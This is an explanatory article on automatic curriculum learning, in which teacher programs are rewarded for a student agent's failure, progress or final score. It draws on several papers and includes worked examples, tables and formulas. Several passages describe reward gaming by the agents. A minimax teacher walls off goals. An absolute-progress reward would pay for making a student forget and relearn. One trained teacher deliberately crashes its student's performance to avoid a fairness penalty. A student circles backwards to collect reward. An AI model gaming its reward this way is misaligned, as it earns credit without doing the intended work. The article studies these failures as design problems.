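# Teacher agents rewarded for a student's learning: automatic curricula and environment design

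## Two learners, one of which trains the other

Automatic curriculum learning is a family of machine learning methods in which one program, the teacher, decides what another program, the student, practises. Depending on the system, the teacher picks exercises from a fixed list, lays out the walls of a simulated maze or writes mathematics problems. Some teachers follow a fixed rule, while others also learn and are rewarded for how the student performs or how much it improves. Papers also call the student the protagonist, solver or learner, and the teacher the adversary, generator, challenger or proposer.

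The practical motive is that many tasks are too hard to learn directly. A program that learns by trial and error needs an occasional success. Matiisen, Oliver and colleagues (2017) point out in *Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning* that the number of random attempts needed to solve a task grows exponentially with the number of steps before the reward. Practicing on easier versions first can make the hard version learnable.

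Most of these systems use reinforcement learning, in which an agent acts in an environment and learns from numerical rewards. The agent's policy gives the probability of each possible action in every situation. An episode is one attempt from start to finish, such as one run through a maze, and the return is the total reward over that episode. If a maze gives one point for reaching the goal and nothing otherwise, an agent that reaches it in 30 runs out of 100 has an average return of 0.3. The agent learns by changing its policy to raise the expected return. If the policy is a neural network, this means changing the network's parameters.

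A curriculum is the sequence of tasks on which a student trains. The order matters more in reinforcement learning than in training on a fixed set of labelled examples, because a reinforcement learner produces its own training data (Narvekar, Peng and colleagues, 2020, *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains*). What it experiences in a task depends on its policy, which earlier tasks have shaped. The teacher's choice of task therefore partly determines what the student will experience in later tasks.

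### The inner loop and the outer loop

Training runs in two nested loops. The inner loop trains the student on whatever the teacher supplies, and the outer loop trains the teacher on the results. In each turn of the outer loop, the teacher sets a task, the student practises it for a while and is scored on a test, and the teacher's policy is updated to make choices that earned a high reward more likely.

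Li, Tio and Varakantham (2026), in *Efficient Unsupervised Environment Design through Hierarchical Policy Representation Learning*, give a clean recent example, with students that learn to land a simulated spacecraft, walk on two legs or get through mazes. Their teacher builds levels. A level is one fully specified environment, which results from fixing every free parameter of an adjustable one, for example where the walls of a maze stand. Before each turn the student plays a set of test levels that stays the same throughout, and the list of its scores $p_1, \dots, p_m$ is all that the teacher sees of it. The teacher answers with the parameters of a new level. The student trains there for a fixed number of steps and then plays the test levels again, which gives new scores $p'_1, \dots, p'_m$. The teacher's reward is

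$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} (p'_i - p_i) - \eta \cdot cv$$

where $cv$ is the spread of the changes relative to their average and $\eta$ sets how much that counts. Without the penalty, a teacher could do well by improving the student on some levels while it got worse on others. When the budget of levels runs out, the student goes in the bin and a fresh one takes its place. The teacher keeps what it has learned.

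This takes a lot of computation, since each piece of experience for the teacher requires a whole round of student training. Li and colleagues therefore fit a generative model to the score lists they have already collected. Given a student's current scores and a new level, the model generates a likely next list of scores. The teacher trains on a mixture of real and synthetic turns. They also argue that the initial computation is spread over every later student that the finished teacher trains.

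Matiisen and colleagues instead want a teacher that is useful to its first student within a single training run. That leaves no time to train the teacher by ordinary reinforcement learning, so their teachers are simple rules that use recent scores to estimate which task is worth setting next. A teacher that has taught many students at least has a chance to learn that an exercise with no visible effect helps later, but these rules have only the last few scores to go by.

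### The teacher's decision problem

The student is the teacher's environment. Matiisen and colleagues formulate this as a partially observable Markov decision process, the standard model for a sequence of decisions made without seeing the full state. The hidden state consists of the student's network parameters and the internal state of the algorithm that updates them. The teacher's action is the choice of a task, its observation is a score, and its reward, in the reinforcement learning version, is the change in score since the student last trained on that task.

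In *Reinforcement Teaching*, Lewandowski, Muslimani and colleagues (2022) treat the student's parameters as the true hidden state, which in principle contains everything there is to know about the student, but find that a teacher can hardly use them. They tested teachers on Four Rooms, a small grid maze, and Fetch Reach, a simulated robot arm, and measured the area under the student's learning curve, which is larger when the student learns faster or ends up better. Students whose teachers received the raw parameters scored 2.1 on Four Rooms and 13.9 on Fetch Reach. Scores rose to 26.5 and 34.6 when teachers instead received a compressed summary of the student's behaviour, which pairs a sample of situations with the student's responses to them. Hand-picked statistics came close, at 24.6 and 31.2. For these small students in simple worlds, information about the student's behaviour was far more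 useful to the teacher than the student's parameters. *GACL* (2025), a paper on curricula for robots, makes a related criticism of stateless teachers, which receive no information about the student and so cannot model how its performance relates to the difficulty of a task.

Teachers also differ in the actions they can take. In the experiments of Lewandowski and colleagues, the teacher moves the student's starting position in a maze, changes the goals of the robot arm or, in a different use of the same method, sets the step size of the algorithm that trains an image classifier. Where the student is a language model, the action can be the text of a problem or a piece of advice. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) let the teacher build levels, and named the general problem unsupervised environment design.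 The designer supplies only an environment with free parameters, and an automatic procedure has to turn it into levels that suit the student at its current stage. A teacher that builds levels can produce impossible ones, such as mazes without a way out, whereas a teacher choosing from a short list of sound exercises can at worst waste the student's time on the wrong one.

### What the teacher earns its reward for

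The baseline is domain randomization, which draws levels at random. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) treats it as the special case in which the teacher's payoff is the same for every level. Li and colleagues credit it with strong results without the need for a complicated teacher. According to Dennis and colleagues, its weakness is that random draws rarely produce structure (blocks scattered over a grid seldom line up into a wall) and do not adapt to the student's progress.

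Every other scheme pays the teacher for something about the student. Write $m(\theta)$ for the score of a student with parameters $\theta$, $\theta'$ for its parameters after a round of training, and $\theta_T$ for those at the end of the whole run. The payments then fall into three groups:

- payment for the student's present failure or difficulty, in the plainest case $1 - m(\theta)$
- payment for the student's change after an update, $m(\theta') - m(\theta)$, which the literature calls learning progress
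- payment for the student's performance at the end, $m(\theta_T)$, or for how soon it reaches a set standard

A teacher rewarded only for the student's low return is a minimax teacher, and Dennis and colleagues note that the surest way for it to get a low return is to build a maze with an unreachable goal. Two refinements guard against this. One replaces failure with regret, the gap between the best return achievable on a level and the student's own. The other favours levels that the student solves some of the time. Both still measure the student before it has learned anything from the level. Designers who use them assume that such levels are also the instructive ones, which is often a reasonable assumption, but the reward doesn't measure whether the student learns from them. Only rewards for change in the student's performance or for its final performance reward the teacher's influence on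 learning.

Those two are closely related. If a student's score on a task goes from $x_0$ to $x_1$ to $x_2$ to $x_3$, the changes add up to $x_3 - x_0$, because the intermediate scores cancel. Matiisen and colleagues use this to show that a teacher which maximises its total reward for changes over a whole run also maximises the student's final scores. They sum over all tasks instead of counting only the hardest one, because a beginner may score zero on the hardest task for a long time, which would give the teacher nothing to learn from. Lewandowski and colleagues also started with a reward that was hard to learn from, minus one for every step until the student reached a target score. Adding the change in score does not alter which teaching policy is best, because the intermediate scores again cancel, but it made the teacher much easier to train. The area under the student's learning curve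 rose from 20.3 to 26.5 on Four Rooms and from 16.5 to 34.6 on Fetch Reach. The equivalence holds over the whole run, but not for a teacher that looks only one round ahead.

### One student, two tasks, three rounds

An invented example shows how much these rewards can differ. A student has two skills. It finds a target within a room 20 per cent of the time and finds the doorway out of a room 40 per cent of the time. The easy task is a single room with a target in it, so the student's success rate is 0.20. The hard task puts the target in a second room behind a doorway, which requires both skills, so the success rate is 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. A round consists of 50 attempts at one task. Suppose that a round with at least ten successes halves the student's failure rate in every skill the task uses, and that a round with fewer successes teaches nothing.

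If the student practices the hard task in round one, 50 attempts yield four successes on average, too few for it to improve. If it practices the easy task instead, 50 attempts yield ten successes, and target-finding rises from 0.2 to 0.6. This triples its score on the hard task to 0.24, even though it has not practiced doorways. In round two, the hard task therefore yields twelve successes, which is enough to learn from, and the student's score on it rises to 0.56. A third round, again on the hard task, raises the score to 0.77.

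| | Easy, then hard, then hard: score on easy / hard task | Hard every time: score on easy / hard task |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.20 / 0.08 | 0.20 / 0.08 |
| After round 1 | 0.60 / 0.24 | 0.20 / 0.08 |
| After round 2 | 0.80 / 0.56 | 0.20 / 0.08 |
| After round 3 | 0.90 / 0.77 | 0.20 / 0.08 |

A minimax teacher earns 0.92 for setting the hard task and 0.80 for setting the easy one, so it sets the hard task. The student learns nothing, so the teacher faces the same choice in every round and earns 2.76 over three rounds, the most that any sequence can earn. The useful sequence would have earned it 2.00, so the student's learning lowers this teacher's reward. A degenerate curriculum is a sequence that earns the teacher reward while the student learns little or nothing useful.

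A teacher rewarded for the change in the sum of both scores gets 0.56 for starting with the easy task and nothing for starting with the hard one. The hard task gives the larger reward in round two (0.52 against 0.28) and again in round three, so this teacher finds the useful sequence one step at a time. A teacher rewarded with the final score on the hard task would prefer the same sequence, since none of the other seven gets above 0.63, but it gets no reward until the end and has to try sequences on many students. A teacher that always sets the task with a score closest to one half sets the easy task twice, so its student starts the hard task a round late and finishes with a respectable 0.63.

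The numbers above are made up, but Matiisen and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained agents to cross four connected rooms in the video game Minecraft, with walls and lava in the way. Agents that trained only on the full maze made no progress, while agents whose curriculum began with a single room learned to cross all four.

### Where the ideas come from

Each part of the scheme has an older history. Animal trainers have long worked from easy to hard, a method called shaping. Wang, Chen and Zhu (2020), in *A Survey on Curriculum Learning*, trace this idea from the psychologist B. F. Skinner to a pole-balancing controller that Selfridge and colleagues trained on long, light poles before short, heavy ones, then to Jeffrey Elman's grammar-learning networks and to Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, who proposed curriculum learning as a general concept in 2009. Their answer to whether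 it helps is "yes, but not always". Zhang and Parkes (2008), in *Value-Based Policy Teaching with Active Indirect Elicitation*, introduced the idea of an outside party that alters an agent's surroundings for its own purposes. Their teacher attaches a limited supply of extra rewards, such as gold stars, to certain situations so that the behaviour it wants becomes the agent's best choice. Zhang, Chen and Parkes, in *A General Approach to Environment Design with One Agent*, extended this to other limited changes, such as obstacles or lighting. However, their agent has a fixed way of deciding. It replans when it sees the gold stars and would return to its old behaviour once they were gone, whereas a student that learns keeps the effect. Learning progress comes from research on intrinsic motivation, the pull of an activity for its own sake. Matiisen and colleagues took it from Oudeyer and Kaplan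 (2007), in *What is Intrinsic Motivation?*. In experiments on robots that choose their own activities, Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007), in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, worked from an observation that also applies to teachers. A robot that seeks out whatever it predicts worst gets stuck in front of random noise, or keeps running into a wall because it cannot foresee the bounce. If it instead seeks a fall in its own prediction errors, it soon leaves the noise and the wall alone, because the errors never fall there.

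## Paying the teacher for measured learning progress

The robots of Oudeyer and colleagues chose their activities by how fast their own prediction errors fell. A learning-progress teacher applies the same rule to a student program, setting the tasks at which the student is currently improving. The simplest such teachers treat the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler faces a row of slot machines with unknown payouts and learns about a machine only by playing it. Each task is a machine, and its payout is the change in the student's score. The payouts keep changing because the student stops improving at a task once it has mastered it, and may start improving at a task that was previously too hard.

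### A bandit over tasks

Matiisen and colleagues keep one number per task, a running estimate $Q$ of how fast the student's score on it is changing. In the variant they call Online, a round goes like this:

1. The teacher usually sets the task whose estimate is furthest from zero. One time in ten it sets a random task, so that no estimate stays out of date for good.
2. The student trains on the task for a while and gets a score.
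3. The reward $r$ is that score minus the score from the last time the student trained on the same task.
4. The teacher moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards the new reward, $Q \leftarrow 0.1\,r + 0.9\,Q$.

A slope estimated from two scores is unreliable because either score may be a fluke. The Naive variant therefore sets the same task ten times in a row and fits a straight line through the scores, which wastes training when the student isn't improving on that task. Window fits its line through the last ten scores on each task, even if other tasks came in between. Sampling stores the last ten rewards for each task, picks one at random from each set, and chooses the task whose reward has the largest absolute value.

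The teacher favors the task whose slope is furthest from zero because neural networks forget. While the student concentrates on a second task, its score on the first may fall, giving that task a negative slope. A teacher that favored the highest slope would rank the first task last, just when the student needs to go back to it. With the absolute value of the slope, a task that is getting worse gets as much practice as one that is improving at the same rate. Tasks with flat scores are practiced only when the teacher picks at random, whether the student has mastered them or can't do them at all.

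In the first test, a network read two decimal numbers digit by digit and wrote out their sum. The tasks differed in the length of the numbers, up to nine digits. Matiisen and colleagues counted the training steps until the student got 99 per cent of held-out sums right, over three runs. Teachers that used absolute slopes reached this level sooner than both random practice and the best hand-made curriculum from earlier work. When the lengths of the two numbers could vary separately, most of this advantage disappeared. The hand-made curriculum was hard to beat, and an even mixture of all tasks did nearly as well. The Window variant did best in the first version and Naive in the second, but ranking by absolute slope helped almost all variants.

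In Minecraft the curriculum had five steps, from a single room to the full four-room maze. A hand-tuned schedule spent 200,000 steps on the first, 400,000 on each of the next three and 600,000 on the last. The Window teacher roughly matched its result without a preset schedule, while students trained on an even mixture learned about ten times more slowly. These results come from three runs and exclude unsuccessful ones. In the single room, the student could collect almost the full reward by circling backwards. A penalty for reversing fixed most runs, and the team discarded some that still failed. A teacher that receives only scores cannot detect this problem, because the scores also rise as the student gets better at circling backwards.

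### What to measure

*Automated Curriculum Learning for Neural Networks* (Graves, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) compared a range of progress measures. Its students learn from examples with known answers, so the score is a loss, a number that falls as the network's predictions improve. Its bandit algorithm, Exp3.S, has guarantees that hold even if payouts change arbitrarily. Matiisen and colleagues had tried algorithms of this family and found them weak. They attributed this to the algorithms making no assumptions about how payouts change, even though learning curves change smoothly.

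The main candidates were:

- prediction gain, the fall in loss on the very batch of examples that the student has just trained on
- self prediction gain, the fall in loss on a fresh batch from the same task
- target prediction gain, the fall in loss on a batch from the final task
- complexity gain, the increase in the amount of information that the network's weights hold

Prediction gain is the cheapest and has a built-in flaw, which a short calculation brings out. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss on one batch, which gives the direction and size of the change in the weights that the batch calls for, and let $\alpha$ be the size of the training step. A small step lowers the loss on that same batch by about $\alpha\lVert g\rVert^2$. Averaged over batches, this is

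$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\lVert g\rVert^2 = \alpha\,\lVert\mathbb{E}\,g\rVert^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\lVert g-\mathbb{E}\,g\rVert^2$$

The first term on the right is the student's expected progress on the task as a whole. The second measures how much the batches differ from each other, and it stays positive even when the first is zero. For example, a student predicting random digits has nothing left to learn once it knows how often each digit occurs. Yet after training on each batch, it will predict that batch slightly better than before, so the teacher is still rewarded for choosing the task. Rewarding learning progress was supposed to steer Oudeyer's robot away from noise, and measuring progress on the training batch brings back some of the problem. Using a fresh batch removes the second term but makes the estimate noisier.

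Graves and colleagues ran each measure ten times on three sets of tasks. In the first set, the student predicted text that simpler models had generated from the King James Bible, some with almost no structure and some with a lot. Most measures, including prediction gain, led the teacher to favour the structured text over the nearly unstructured text, though prediction gain did so more slowly and less surely than complexity gain.

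In the second set of tasks, the student had to repeat a sequence of bits a given number of times. Lengths and repeats each ranged from 1 to 13, giving 169 tasks. Students that trained only on the hardest task never learned it. Students taught with the best complexity measure learned it about twice as fast as those trained on an even mixture of tasks. The three prediction gains in the list were somewhat faster than the mixture. Two approximations that took little compute, one of them the squared gradient, did much worse than having no teacher. The curriculum under the best measure began with short sequences and many repeats, then moved to long sequences and few repeats, which separated the two sources of difficulty. The loss also fell on many tasks that the teacher rarely set.

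On the third set, 20 kinds of question about short stories, prediction gain clearly beat the even mixture, and self prediction gain beat it by a smaller margin. The other measures matched the even mixture or did worse, though complexity gain had an early lead.

The biased measure was the most consistent one for ordinarily trained networks, ahead of measures closer to what the designer cares about. Target prediction gain measures progress on the final task directly, but it is noisy, and early in training the student can't improve on that task. Both papers also note how well training on an even mixture of tasks works. Graves and colleagues suspect that the tasks on which the student is improving fastest dominate its updates anyway, so the mixture acts as an implicit curriculum, though it wastes some examples.

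A bandit chooses from a list of tasks, but many environments have settings that can take any value in a range, such as the height of an obstacle. *Teacher Algorithms for Curriculum Learning of Deep RL in Continuously Parameterized Environments* (Portelas, Colas and colleagues, 2019) presents a method for these environments called ALP-GMM. For each task the student tries, the teacher records the settings and the absolute learning progress, which is the absolute difference between the student's return and its return on the most similar earlier task. The teacher periodically fits a mixture of Gaussian clusters to these records. To choose a task, it picks a cluster with a probability that rises with the cluster's average progress, then samples from that cluster. A fraction of tasks is instead drawn at random. The most similar earlier task is seldom identical, so some of the measured progress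 may reflect a difference in difficulty.

### Down and up again

Signed changes in a student's score add up to the last score minus the first. Absolute changes add up to more than that if the student loses ground and regains it.

| Route of the student's score | Signed progress | Absolute progress | Gains only, losses ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 → 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.2 → 0.5 → 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
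| 0.2 → 0.8 → 0.2 → 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 1.2 |

Each further drop and recovery adds 1.2 to the absolute total. A teacher that maximised this total over a long run would do best to keep teaching the student something, erasing it and teaching it again. With signed progress, a drop and recovery leaves the total unchanged, as long as the student is back at 0.8 by the end. If later rewards are discounted slightly, the drop and recovery reduce the total a little. At a discount of 10 per cent per change, the total is 0.6 − 0.54 + 0.486, or about 0.55, instead of 0.6.

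Matiisen and colleagues keep the signed sum as the formal objective and use the absolute value only to choose the next task. Although this choice favors tasks with falling scores, the teacher can't learn to cause the falls, because it doesn't store the effect of one task on another. If practicing subtraction damages the student's addition, the teacher detects the drop only when it next sets addition, and records it under addition. It therefore can't learn to set subtraction so that the student has to relearn addition afterwards. It also ranks tasks by their recent rewards, without estimating their rewards several rounds ahead. In the Online variant, a gain followed by an equal loss also nearly cancels out, since a gain of 0.6 moves an estimate from 0 to 0.06 and a loss of 0.6 then moves it to −0.006.

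If learning either of two tasks makes the student forget the other, such a teacher could still get stuck alternating between them, because the student would have something to relearn each time. This would waste the student's time, even though the teacher hadn't planned it. To plan the cycle, a teacher would have to track the student's state and learn from rewards that arrive several rounds later.

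### A teacher with foresight

The teachers in Lewandowski and colleagues' *Reinforcement Teaching* have both of these abilities. Each teacher is itself a reinforcement learner, and one of its episodes is the entire training of one student. To learn its policy, the teacher trained 300 students in a small maze, 90 in Four Rooms and 50 with the robot arm.

The teacher sees only a compressed summary of the student's behaviour. A small network encodes each pair of situation and response, and the method pools the codes into a single vector. The order of the pairs doesn't matter, and neither does the student's internal layout, so a teacher can transfer to students with a different architecture.

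The set score that ends the minus one per round is 0.6 in Four Rooms and 0.9 for the arm. Adding the change in score to that reward is a case of potential-based reward shaping, a technique that Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999. The designer assigns a value, the potential, to every state and pays the learner for the difference between successive states. Here the potential is the student's score $m$, and over a run of $N$ rounds the teacher collects

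$$-N + m(\theta_N) - m(\theta_0)$$

A student that climbs from 0.1 to 0.6 in 12 rounds earns the teacher −11.5. If the student's score collapses halfway and the climb takes 15 rounds instead, the teacher earns −14.5. Making the student's score drop now lowers the teacher's reward by one for each extra round needed to recover. The final score still counts, but as long as scores lie between 0 and 1, it affects the total less than a single round does.

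This protection depends on rewarding the size of the change. For students whose scores have no fixed scale, Lewandowski and colleagues suggest a reward of +1 for any rise and −1 for any fall, and these rewards no longer cancel. On their own, they would give the teacher a total of 5 for a crash from 0.8 to 0.2 in one round followed by a recovery in six small steps. The −1 per round prevents that, since each rising round then nets 0 and each falling round −2. But a slow, steady climb now earns the same total as a fast one, so the teacher has no incentive to speed up learning.

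In all three worlds, students with the trained teacher learned faster, ended up better or both, compared with students who had a random teacher, no teacher or one of two earlier trained designs. The method did less well at setting the step size for an image classifier. In that task, the teacher could double, halve or keep the step size during training, and was compared with Adam, a widely used optimiser, at its best constant step size. On an artificial classification problem, only the behaviour-based teachers clearly beat Adam. A teacher trained on artificial data then also beat it on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, two sets of small greyscale images, even with a type of network it had never taught. On CIFAR-10, a set of colour photographs, the constant step size was better. Lewandowski and colleagues suggest that the artificial data had not prepared the teacher for the difficulties of real photographs.

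### Rewards for a teammate's learning

The teacher can also take part in the task. In *Learning to Teach in Cooperative Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Omidshafiei, Kim and colleagues, 2018), two agents learn a cooperative game side by side and can advise each other. Before acting, an agent may ask its teammate for advice. The teammate either suggests an action or declines. If it suggests one, the agent takes that action and learns from the result. In each round of training, both agents learn the game from scratch under the current advising policies, and then those policies are updated based on how much the advised agent learned.

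The obvious shortcut is to reward the adviser with the points scored in the game after its advice. Omidshafiei and colleagues tried this in a simple repeated game with two actions. The advisers learned always to recommend the best action, and the team's score rose. But the students played badly when the researchers tested them without advice. They had followed good instructions without ever trying the alternatives, so they had not learned why the instructions were good.

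They then compared six teacher rewards meant to track learning itself. The table gives the students' final score in three games. In Hallway and Room, two agents that each see only their own position have to reach opposite goals. Hallway takes place in a corridor and Room on a larger grid.

| What the adviser earned reward for | Repeated game | Hallway | Room |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice at all | 2.75 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
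| Rise in the team's expected score after the student's update | 4.16 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| Gap, in the teacher's estimate, between the best action and the one the student intended | 4.52 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Fall in the student's loss | 3.88 | 0.13 | 0.37 |
| Size of the student's gradient | 4.41 | 0.22 | 0.56 |
| Reduction in the student's error at predicting future reward | 3.36 | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| Student's own estimate of its prospects is above a threshold | 4.52 | 0.77 | 0.68 |

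All six teacher rewards helped in the repeated game. In the Hallway, five of them, including the first, which is the most literal measure of learning progress, left students worse off than no advice. Omidshafiei and colleagues attribute this to noise, because the team's expected score depends heavily on how the agents start out, and measuring it requires extra games after every piece of advice. They suggest that the threshold reward worked because its yes-or-no signal filters out the noise. Graves and colleagues similarly found that the measures closest to the goal were the hardest to learn from.

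The payment that worked best is an odd measure of progress, because it depends on how well the student expects to do rather than on how much that expectation has changed. An adviser could in principle earn it by making a student overconfident. That didn't happen here, since the actual scores were the highest in the table and almost the same in every Hallway run. The trained advisers also behaved sensibly. In the Hallway they recommended opposite directions to each other and sometimes suggested exploratory moves. When each piece of advice carried a half-point penalty, one agent took over the advising and the other mostly stopped giving advice.

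### A fairness term, and what it taught the teacher

Li and colleagues (February 2026) subtract $\eta \cdot cv$ from the teacher's reward to penalize uneven progress, where $cv$ is the coefficient of variation of the student's gains across levels. For example, a student that gains 0.15 on each of two levels has the same total gain, 0.3, as one that gains 0.5 on one level and loses 0.2 on the other, but $cv$ is 0 for the first student and 3.3 for the second.

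Li and colleagues limited every teacher to 50 levels per student and let it practise on 50 students, or 2,500 levels in all. They compared their teacher with random levels, PAIRED (the regret-seeking teacher of Dennis and colleagues) and ACCEL, which makes new levels by randomly editing old ones. Averaged over unseen levels and five runs, the new teacher's students scored highest in Lunar Lander, the two-legged walker and mazes, though ACCEL's students did better on some individual Lunar Lander levels. The limit suits a teacher that has already practised on dozens of students. It is also far from ACCEL's usual conditions, in which a single student gets 30,000 updates, compared with 1,000 per student here.

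It is hard to tell how much of the lead comes from the reward. A version with the same reward but without the generative model that produces synthetic experience only matched ACCEL in Lunar Lander and the mazes, so the synthetic data seems to account for much of the difference there. None of the reported experiments removes the fairness term.

With $\eta$ set to 10 in Lunar Lander, the teacher began by building levels that made the student's performance drop sharply, and from then on the student improved steadily on all test levels. Li and colleagues think the drop helped the teacher avoid large fairness penalties later in the run, and the formula supports this explanation. If the scores on three levels change by 0.02, 0.00 and −0.01, the average change is tiny, so $cv$ is 4.6 and the penalty is 46. Adding 0.2 to each change leaves the changes exactly as uneven but makes the average large,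 and the penalty falls to about 0.75. Small improvements therefore bring large penalties, while a student with a lot of performance to recover can improve with small ones. The initial drop is also penalized little if it is even across levels, because the formula ignores the sign of the average. Once the student recovers, the progress part of the reward fully offsets the loss.

Here the student lost skill and later regained it, which is half of the cycle in the earlier table, under a trained teacher rewarded for signed progress. With signed progress, the loss and the recovery cancel, so the drop did not change the teacher's total progress reward, and a second term in the reward made the drop worthwhile. The drop happened once per run, whereas a reward for absolute progress would have encouraged repeated drops. It did no visible lasting harm, since these students still finished ahead of those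 of every rival teacher.

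## Paying the teacher for a gap between a stronger player and the student

A teacher that only tracks the student's progress can't distinguish a task the student has mastered from an impossible one. But if a second player succeeds at a task and the student fails, the task is possible and the student still has something to learn. Several designs therefore reward the teacher for the gap between the two players' performance.

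### A teacher that does the task first

In asymmetric self-play, the teacher is the stronger player. In *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play* (Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues, 2017), two policies, Alice and Bob, take turns controlling the same simulated body. Alice, the teacher, goes first. It moves around, flips switches or swims somewhere, and ends its turn with a stop action. Then Bob, the student, takes over. In the reverse game, Bob has to undo what Alice did and get back to the starting state. In the repeat game, the simulator resets and Bob has to reach the state in which Alice stopped. The reverse game needs a world with reversible actions, and the repeat game needs one that the simulator can reset at least once.

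Both players earn their rewards from the clock alone:

$$R_{\text{student}} = -\gamma\, t_B \qquad\qquad R_{\text{teacher}} = \gamma \max(0,\; t_B - t_A)$$

Here $t_A$ is the number of steps the teacher took before stopping, $t_B$ is the number the student needed, and $\gamma$ is a scaling constant. The teacher and student share a limit of $t_{\max}$ steps. If the student runs out of steps, $t_B$ is set to $t_{\max} - t_A$.

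The teacher is therefore rewarded for the extra time the student takes. If the student fails the task, the reward is $t_{\max} - 2t_A$, so each step the teacher spends setting the task lowers the reward by two. The table uses a limit of 80 steps, as in one of the experiments, and $\gamma = 1$.

| Task | Teacher's steps | Student's steps | Teacher's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, and the student knows it | 5 | 5 | 0 |
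| Short, and the student is slow | 10 | 25 | 15 |
| Short, and the student fails | 10 | 70 | 60 |
| Long, and the student fails | 30 | 50 | 20 |
| Very long, and the student fails | 45 | 35 | 0 |

The teacher earns the most reward by setting the task that it can finish fastest among those the student can't complete. Sukhbaatar and colleagues designed the reward this way because such a task should be only just beyond the student's abilities. Speed is an imperfect measure of difficulty, since a ten-step trick may be harder to discover than a thirty-step walk. In the repeat game, the teacher can't set an impossible task, because it has just done the task itself.

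Sukhbaatar and colleagues also work out where the game should end. They assume a world with finitely many states, actions with fixed results, policies stored as lookup tables, and starting points that cover the whole world. They then consider a Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing only its own policy. The teacher's reward must be zero there, because if it were positive on some task, the student would be taking longer than necessary and could gain by speeding up. The student must also know the quickest route between any two states. Otherwise, the teacher could set a route on which the student is slow, take the quick way itself and be rewarded for the difference.

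This argument assumes that each player can change its policy as much as it likes. Real training makes small adjustments, and a small adjustment doesn't lead a teacher to a task that it never sets. Sukhbaatar and colleagues concede that the student is then guaranteed to be quick only on the tasks it receives, and that using neural networks instead of lookup tables removes even that guarantee. David Held and colleagues had judged the scheme inherently unstable, but Sukhbaatar and colleagues reply that this analysis relied on a sudden jump in the student's policy, which they consider unlikely in practice.

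### What the student gained, and where the teacher was narrow

In the experiments, the student alternated between self-play and a target task with an ordinary reward. The teacher never played the target task. One test used a hallway of 25 positions. A random teacher helped the student at first but later held it back, because a random walk seldom goes far, so the student never practiced long trips. A trained teacher began with easy problems and built harder ones, and its student did as well as an agent that earned a bonus for visiting rarely seen positions.

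A second test used a small grid with a light switch, a switch that opens a door, and a flag behind the door. In one training run that Sukhbaatar and colleagues examined closely, the teacher touched no objects at first, then one, then two and three. The student learned to reach the flag in far fewer episodes than one trained only on the flag task. The scheme also worked for a car that must rock its way out of a valley, a swimming worm that collects apples, and the opening minutes of the strategy game StarCraft, where the agent must mine minerals, build a barracks and train soldiers. On the car and worm tasks it roughly matched the best exploration methods of the time, though the worm earned its first rewards sooner. In StarCraft it beat the bonus for rare states.

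These comparisons count only the episodes of the target task. Sukhbaatar and colleagues leave out self-play because it uses no reward from the environment, but it still takes computation. In one version of the worm experiment, three quarters of the steps in each training batch came from self-play.

The worm's teacher also tended to swim in one direction before handing over, so it mostly taught the student to move that way. Sukhbaatar and colleagues attribute this to the ordinary reinforcement learning objective of maximising average reward. If one task gives the teacher a reward of 60 and another gives 55, always setting the first gives a higher average than alternating between them. The paper suggests training several teachers and penalising them for being alike.

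A second weakness showed up in the grid with the light switch. The flag task always starts in the dark, so the agent must first turn the light on. In the reverse game the student has to restore the light to its original setting. If the light usually starts on, the teacher learns to turn it off and the student learns to turn it back on, as the flag task requires. If the light usually starts off, the student learns to finish with it off. Sukhbaatar and colleagues varied how often the light started off from 10 to 90 per cent of episodes. Self-play sped up learning of the flag task considerably when the light usually started on, and the benefit shrank as the light started off more often. The teacher's reward does not reflect this difference because it depends only on the game.

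### The same game with a robot arm

*Asymmetric self-play for automatic goal discovery in robotic manipulation* (Plappert, Sampedro and colleagues at OpenAI, 2021) scaled the idea up to a simulated robot arm at a table. The teacher rearranged objects for a fixed number of steps. The final arrangement became the goal, and the student had to reproduce it from the same starting position. The teacher set up to five goals per episode.

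Plappert and colleagues removed time from the teacher's reward. The teacher earned 5 points if the student failed and 1 point for any valid goal, and lost 3 if an object ended up beyond the arm's reach or the camera's view. If the teacher moved nothing or knocked an object off the table, the episode ended without a reward. Every valid goal that the student failed earned the teacher the same 6 points, however long the teacher took to set it, so the reward no longer explicitly favored the quickest task. This reward and the time-based one performed very similarly, so rewarding the teacher for finding quick tasks doesn't seem essential to the curriculum, at least in this setup. The teacher could still only set goals that it could reach itself with the same arm, and it started out as clumsy as the student.

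The teacher has just reached the goal, so its movements can serve as a demonstration. The student trained on them whenever it failed. It didn't do so after a success, because the teacher may have reached the goal by accident and in a roundabout way. Without the demonstrations, the student failed every test task.

With them, the student learned to push, flip, lift and stack blocks, although none of these test tasks were in its training. Comparison students trained directly on the test tasks, some with hand-designed curricula that the team had spent a good deal of time improving, but none of them learned to lift or stack blocks. The teacher also came up with goals that nobody had planned, such as lifting several blocks at once, or building a tower and steadying it with a joint of the arm. A larger version with up to ten objects could set a table and place chess pieces beside a board, but it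 still had trouble with rolling balls, arch-shaped pieces and stacks of more than three blocks. All of this was in simulation, because the method needs to reset the table exactly.

### A teacher that builds the world

The teachers above act in environments they didn't design. They can carry a block across a table, for example, but they can't move the walls of a maze. The teacher in Dennis et al. can move the walls, but it doesn't show that a task is possible by doing it first, so nothing stops it from walling off the goal.

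Their starting point is the standard model of an environment, which consists of actions, observations, states, a rule that gives the probability of each next state, and rewards. They add a set $\Theta$ of free parameters and let the rule for the next state depend on them:

$$\mathcal{T}: S \times A \times \Theta \to \Delta(S)$$

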